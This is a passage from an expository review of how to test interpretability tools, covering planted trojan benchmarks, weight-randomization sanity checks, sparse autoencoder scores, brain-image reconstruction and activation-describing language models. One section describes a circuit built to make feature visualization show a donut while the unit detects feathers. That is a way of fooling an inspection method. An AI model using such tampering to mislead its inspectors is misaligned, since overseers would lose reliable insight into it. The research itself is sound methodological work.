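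The teacher also makes the scores harder to interpret. Bender and colleagues found that the repair improved accuracy even when the data contained no planted correlation, and they infer that it removed other, unknown shortcuts. Another explanation is that the teacher had learned from more data than the classifier, so its labels carried extra knowledge of the task. In that case, some of the improvement on the planted shortcuts would also come from that knowledge rather than from finding the shortcuts. They did rule out extra images alone as the cause of the gains, because on the squares, a teacher that judged the edits at random reduced the classifier to guessing.

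### Are planted shortcuts too easy?

The usual objection to all these tests is that planted associations are stronger and simpler than those a network learns by itself. Casper and colleagues themselves say that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs. If so, a tool's success on these tests is only weak evidence that it is useful in practice. Failure is more informative, because a tool that can't find an association that works 95% of the time is unlikely to find one that works 1% of the time.

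The five tasks in the table partly support the objection, because the repair closed more of the gap for the two shortcuts that researchers had added than for the three that occur naturally. But the tasks differ in other ways, and the hair colour labels are known to contain errors, which puts 100% out of reach on that task. The repair also worked much better on the hair data in the one-sided variant, where it closed 46% of the gap.

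Planted associations aren't always strong, either. The natural-feature trojans worked on 31% to 43% of images, about as strong as the real association between orange minivans in the snow and "snowplow" (6 to 8 of 16 photographs). The fork trojan is broader because it works in any scene, but it isn't unrealistically strong.

In one respect, planted associations may even be harder for a generator to find than natural ones. Classifiers link flowers to bees because the two appear together in photographs, and generators learn from similar photographs. A generator asked for a bee will draw flowers even when the prompt doesn't mention them, so a search is likely to come across them, but no generator draws a fork when asked for a cicada. The trojan benchmark may therefore underestimate how often such tools find natural shortcuts. It may also underestimate how often they report false ones, because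 a generator's own tendencies are most easily mistaken for shortcuts when they match something the classifier could plausibly have learned, and a random pairing like fork and cicada doesn't test for that.

A fairer test would plant associations that a generator already favours, at several strengths. Researchers could train three copies of a classifier on photographs of flies, changing the label to "bee" for 0%, 1% or 10% of the flies on flowers. They could then measure how often each copy mistakes flies on flowers for bees in real photographs, and run the Imagen search on each copy. If the search gave flowers as high a confidence for the 0% copy as for the others, and that copy didn't make the mistake on real photographs, the flowers would be an artifact of Imagen.

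## The same question in feature visualization, brain decoding and language-model probing

Training a copy of the fly classifier without the mislabelled flies would show what the tool produces when there is nothing to find. The same question comes up whenever researchers study one model through another. They have asked it about maps of the pixels that matter to a classifier, images reconstructed from brain scans, and descriptions of a language model's internal state. In several of these cases, much of the result came from the tool.

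### The general problem

The result of such a study depends on several things at once:

$$r=A(f,g,x)$$

Here f is the model under study, g is the tool, x is the data, and A is the whole procedure, including the researcher's choices. In the attack that turned a bee into a fly, f is the ResNet50, g is BigGAN, and x is a set of bee photographs. A single result r can't support a claim about f, because a different f might have given the same result. Such a claim needs evidence that r changes when f changes and everything else stays the same.

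Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure the strength of a result with a ratio:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\Pr(C\mid T)}{\Pr(C\mid \neg T)}$$

Suppose a search returns flowers for 90% of the classifiers that link flowers to bees, and for 60% of those that don't, because the generator often draws flowers anyway (both figures are invented). The ratio is 1.5, so someone who started at even odds that a classifier makes this link should put the probability at 60% after the search returns flowers. If the second figure were 5%, the ratio would be 18 and the probability about 95%, even though the pictures could look the same.

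Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative models raise the denominator of the ratio, because their training rewards output that people find plausible. Making the picture sharper or more realistic doesn't help, because all the information about the target comes from the original recording, and later processing can lose some of it but can't add any.

Picking the best of several attempts also pushes up the lower half. If one attempt at a false claim looks convincing with probability γ, then m independent attempts produce at least one convincing result with probability

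$$\Pr(C\mid\neg T)=1-(1-\gamma)^m$$

In their example, γ is 1 in 50 and a true claim looks convincing 90% of the time, so a single attempt gives a ratio of 45. Reporting the best of 20 attempts raises the denominator from 2% to 33% and cuts the ratio to 2.7. Casper and colleagues' ten attempts at finding a natural patch lower the ratio in the same way.

Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. They advise measuring the denominator by running the whole procedure, including selection, on a case where the target is absent. Such a case is hard to construct.

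### Scrambling the model under study

The simplest such case is a network with random weights, which Adebayo and colleagues used in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows the result of a feature-attribution method as colours laid over the photograph. It involves no image generator, but a map that traces the outline of a bird looks sensible whether or not the classifier used the outline.

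The test replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map, and compares the two. Adebayo and colleagues randomized all the weights together, the layers cumulatively, and one layer at a time. They illustrate the idea with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes when the weights do. In a second test, they train the network on the same photographs with shuffled labels.

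Randomizing the network's weights is the simplest test of a tool because it changes only f, while the photograph and the method stay the same. Unlike a test with a planted trojan, it doesn't require knowing what the trained network has learned, only that the randomized one has learned nothing. If the map stays the same after randomization, it wasn't showing anything the network learned in training.

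Some popular methods failed. According to a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the weights or the training data, although both methods had done well on other measures. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a map from another method in which a bird is still visible after several blocks of weights were randomized. It also shows that when a method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, the map of a handwritten 3 still looks like a 3 on a network fitted to randomized data, presumably because the multiplication copies the digit into the map.

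*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tried that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, but that the test's outcome depends on how one randomizes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map could still highlight the wrong regions.

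### A random network is not an empty one

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it still processes its input, so an interpretability tool may find patterns in its output. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with sparse autoencoders.

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of internal numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, corresponds to something the language model has learned. There are far too many features to read through, so another language model writes a description of each one. It then gets text with some words marked and predicts from the description whether the marked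 words activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score measures how good these predictions are.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word fresh random numbers as input every time it appeared. Most of what the score measures therefore seems to come from the text, the x in the formula, where the same word always enters the network as the same numbers.

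The trained and scrambled models did differ in other ways. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they stood for something more abstract. In the scrambled models, most features stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also point out that the autoencoders may be describing the scrambled models correctly, since those models do little more than pass on the structure of their input. In that case the autoencoder works, but its score doesn't measure what the model learned.

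The gap between trained and scrambled versions was larger, however, in the small Pythia models, and earlier work had used the same kind of score to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Autoencoders also did much better on trained networks than on random ones when the data were chess games. A good score on one model is therefore hard to interpret without the score of its scrambled copy.

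### Synthetic images against photographs

Another way to judge a tool is to ask whether its results help people predict what the model does better than they could without it. Feature visualization adjusts an image until it strongly activates one unit inside a network, much as the pixel-based attacks adjusted an image to produce a wrong label. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared these synthetic images with the photographs that activate the same unit most strongly.

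Borowski and colleagues showed ten people reference images that strongly activated a unit of an Inception V1 network trained on ImageNet, then asked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no references. The synthetic images helped, but less than the photographs, which were meant as a simple baseline. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found the same pattern, and experts did no better than lay people. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

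The new photographs came from the extremes of activation to make the task as easy as possible, so both figures are probably too high for ordinary photographs. The comparison may also favour photographs a little, because a person can match one street scene with another without knowing which part of it the unit responds to. But the aim is to predict how the network responds to photographs, so that advantage is partly real.

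A similar experiment would work for attacks through an image generator. One group of people could see generated failures and another could see real ones, and both groups would then predict which photographs the classifier will get wrong.

A synthetic image can also be misleading about how a network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to a network. The circuit contains a detector that distinguishes photographs from feature visualizations with 99.49% accuracy. The altered unit responds to feathers when the input is a photograph and to donuts when it is a visualization in progress, so the finished visualization shows a donut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no detector and relies on visualizations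 activating units far more strongly than photographs do. It gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues say that such tampering may rarely be plausible. They wanted to show that a network can treat visualizations and photographs differently, and then looked for the same thing in ordinary networks. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, which is the most one could hope for from a good visualization, and for photographs of different classes. They found that the network processes visualizations largely along different paths from photographs. They also proved that feature visualization can be guaranteed reliable only for networks one already knows a lot about.

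They don't conclude that the method is useless, and Borowski and colleagues' 82% suggests that an image can take an unusual path through a network and still be informative. For generated images, the question is open in each case. Pictures from BigGAN or Stable Diffusion look much more like photographs than feature visualizations do, but You and colleagues' classifiers still easily told them apart from photographs. Comparing the ResNet-50's activations layer by layer for Imagen's flies and photographed flies would show how differently it handles them.

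### Images reconstructed from brain activity

Visual image reconstruction applies image generators to the study of the brain. People look at pictures in a scanner, a regression model converts their brain activity into inputs for an image generator, and the generator produces an image of what they supposedly saw. Recent methods feed CLIP's representations into a diffusion model and produce images that look like photographs.

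Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, two methods that use diffusion models to reconstruct what people saw from their brain activity. Both did fairly well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which their developers had used. On a second dataset, whose test images came from categories absent from the training images, the pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures quite unlike the shapes. An older method, iCNN, which uses neither text nor a diffusion model, performed consistently on both datasets.

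Shirakawa and colleagues then scrambled the brain data. For each voxel, a small volume of brain, they shuffled the recordings across the test pictures, independently of the other voxels. The shuffled data contained no information about the pictures. In StableDiffusionReconstruction, the result shown for each test picture was the most similar of five generated images. With the same selection, the shuffled data also gave convincing results. Selecting the most similar image requires the original picture, so information about the picture gets into the result without coming from the brain data.

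Five attempts are not many, and they were enough because the pipeline can reach only a narrow range of pictures. The dataset's images fall into about 40 groups, such as giraffes or tennis. And when a linear regression predicts a picture's features, the prediction is always a weighted sum of the features of the training pictures:

$$\hat y=\sum_i m_i\,y_i$$

The brain activity sets the weights mᵢ, but the prediction always stays within the span of the training features yᵢ. If those features cover only a few kinds of picture, the output does too. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. A search through a generator has the same kind of limit.

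The usual measure of success hides the problem. It asks whether the prediction is closer to the true picture than to one other test picture. Suppose a method recognizes only the category, and always correctly. With k equally common categories, the other picture has a 1 in k chance of sharing the category, and then the method has to guess. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)$$

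With two categories this is 75%, and with 40 it is almost 99%. A harder test required the predicted CLIP features to be closer to the true picture than to any of 8,859 training pictures. They passed nearly 0% of the time, while the features that iCNN uses did moderately well.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested each generator without brain data, giving it the features of the true picture instead. The two newer methods produced images similar to the picture in meaning but not in appearance, so they couldn't have reproduced what a person saw even with perfect brain data.

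These results come from two methods and one participant per dataset. Brain-Diffuser's developers had not picked the best of five images, and in a later report they showed three of five, chosen at random. Shirakawa and colleagues accept that such pictures are useful for illustrating the kind of thing a person saw, as long as nobody calls them reconstructions.

Brain decoding also offers a good positive test. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw two overlapping images and attended to one. Neither the images nor the generator changes with attention, so if the reconstruction follows the attended image, the difference must come from the brain.

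Kamitani and Shirakawa, who both worked on the 2024 study, use brain decoding to show how much the strength of evidence depends on the criterion. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic. The ratio of the two rates is 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the criterion is to pick out the true picture among 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, a ratio of 90. The candidates have to be similar enough to make this difficult, and the comparison shouldn't use the features that produced the image. Images built from decoded CLIP features scored about 75% in a two-way comparison based on CLIP features, but close to chance (50%) when the comparison used pixels. Searches that filter Stable Diffusion's pictures with CLIP run a similar risk.

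### Descriptions of a language model's activations

Some researchers insert the activations of one language model, the target, into a second model, which answers questions about them. Patchscopes, for example, inserts the activation of a single word. LIT inserts the activations of a whole text into a second model trained on questions and answers about activations. The second model has also learned many facts in its own training, so a correct answer could come from either model.

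*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) first reports how well the describing model does without the target. In a common benchmark, the target reads a text that mentions a country, for example, and the describing model has to name the currency. Given only the text and the question, a Llama model with 8 billion weights got 64% right on average. LIT also got 64% and Patchscopes 38%, although both had access to the activations. With a Ministral model, the text alone gave 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Scores on this benchmark therefore can't show that a description contains anything from inside the target.

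Activations may simply act as a copy of the text. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. The Llama again averaged 64%.

They then invented people to control what information each model had. Each person had six traits, such as a country and a favourite food. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six traits.

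| What the target has learned | What the describing model knows | Patchscopes | LIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people whose traits fit their names | General knowledge only | 23% | 33% |
| The same people with shuffled traits | General knowledge only | 12% | 4% |
| Invented people with made-up traits | General knowledge only | 0% | 0% |
| Invented people with made-up traits | The same made-up facts | 35% | 24% |
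| Nothing about these people | The made-up facts | 37% | 27% |

In the first row, the describing model can predict someone's country from their name. Shuffling the traits removes most of this help, and LIT drops from 33% to 4%, even though the target has learned the shuffled traits just as well. With made-up countries and foods, neither method gets any answers right.

The last two rows are the most damaging. Once the describing model has learned the made-up facts, it does about as well with a target that has learned none of them as with one that has learned them all. An accurate description of the first target would contain none of these facts. Some of the correct answers are probably luck, because each trait in these two rows has at most ten possible values. Patchscopes also produces one output per layer of the describing model and is scored correct if any of them contains the answer. But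 luck doesn't explain why the results are about the same for both targets.

Li and colleagues still consider the methods promising. Their models were fairly small, and nearly all their main tests were questions with short answers. They suggest testing on inputs that the two models would respond to differently on their own. If the describing model changes its answer after receiving the target's activations, the new answer probably comes from the target. DiG-IN uses a similar idea when it searches for images on which two classifiers disagree.

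### Checking a guess with edited text

A tool can be used to suggest associations without being used to judge whether they are real. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies this division to text classifiers. In one of its tasks, a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers often learn shortcuts here, such as treating "never" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction.

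A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns of this kind, each as a small program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then select the patterns associated with a particular label. This shows only that a pattern is in the data, so to test whether a classifier uses it, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the relation between the sentences. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a model from a different developer checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the classifier was using the pattern.

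Nine of the ten patterns passed this check on a classifier called BERT, and six passed on a newer one, RoBERTa. Both classifiers were tested on the same ten patterns, so the language model that proposed them can't account for the difference. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, was strongly associated with contradictions in the data but failed the check on both classifiers.

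Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure where it should find nothing. In reviews labeled positive or negative, the words that go with a label mostly carry the meaning the classifier should respond to, so rewording a review without changing its meaning shouldn't matter. They tested 5 patterns on one set of reviews and 8 on another, and none passed. This provides the count of false positives missing from the survey on planted trojans, but it comes from a single training run of one classifier.

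As with edited images, removing a pattern can change other things in the sentence, and the editing model usually removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any single pattern. In a sample of 100 edits, 94 kept the right label. The method also misses shortcuts that are hard to write as a program, such as topic or style.

Edits are easier to check in text than in images. A program can confirm that the word "never" is gone, but it takes a person or another network to confirm that a flower is gone from a picture and that the fly is otherwise unchanged.

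### Where the tests fail

These fields share three tests: scrambling the target, swapping the tool, and predicting the target's behaviour without the tool.

A scrambled model is a weak control when it is too easy to tell from the real one. An attack on a ResNet50 with random weights would probably produce nonsense, so a search that finds flowers in a trained classifier and nonsense in a random one has passed a very weak test. A classifier trained on shuffled labels is a harder comparison because it has at least learned from photographs. The hardest comparison is a classifier that differs from the target only in the suspected shortcut, like the copy of the fly classifier without the mislabelled flies. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend stating what a control is meant to lack. They also note that a clean control is sometimes impossible because the appearance of the result can't be separated from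 what is being tested. In Väth and colleagues' diffusion edits, a random network was still a useful control because the auxiliary classifier stayed in place.

Getting the same result with a different tool doesn't confirm it, because related tools may agree on something false, as with the grid of generators and classifiers. A different result is ambiguous, because the new tool may not work with the target. When Li and colleagues used LIT to have Ministral describe Llama's activations, Ministral got between 0% and 20% right on the six tasks. Llama got 41% to 84% right when describing its own activations, so we can conclude little from Ministral's low scores about what those activations contain.

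Testing whether a tool helps people predict a model's behaviour is uninformative when they could predict it just as well without the tool. Li and colleagues' benchmark credited the tool with answers that anyone could read off the text, and a classifier's mistakes on blurred or crowded photographs might be just as predictable without a generator. A fair test would have people who have seen the generated images predict the classifier's output on particular photographs before it is run, and would count how often they do better than people who haven't seen those images. For a rare combination such as a crayfish in a net, there may be few photographs to test. Researchers would then have to stage the scene, or use a second generator and a classifier trained without the suspected shortcut.
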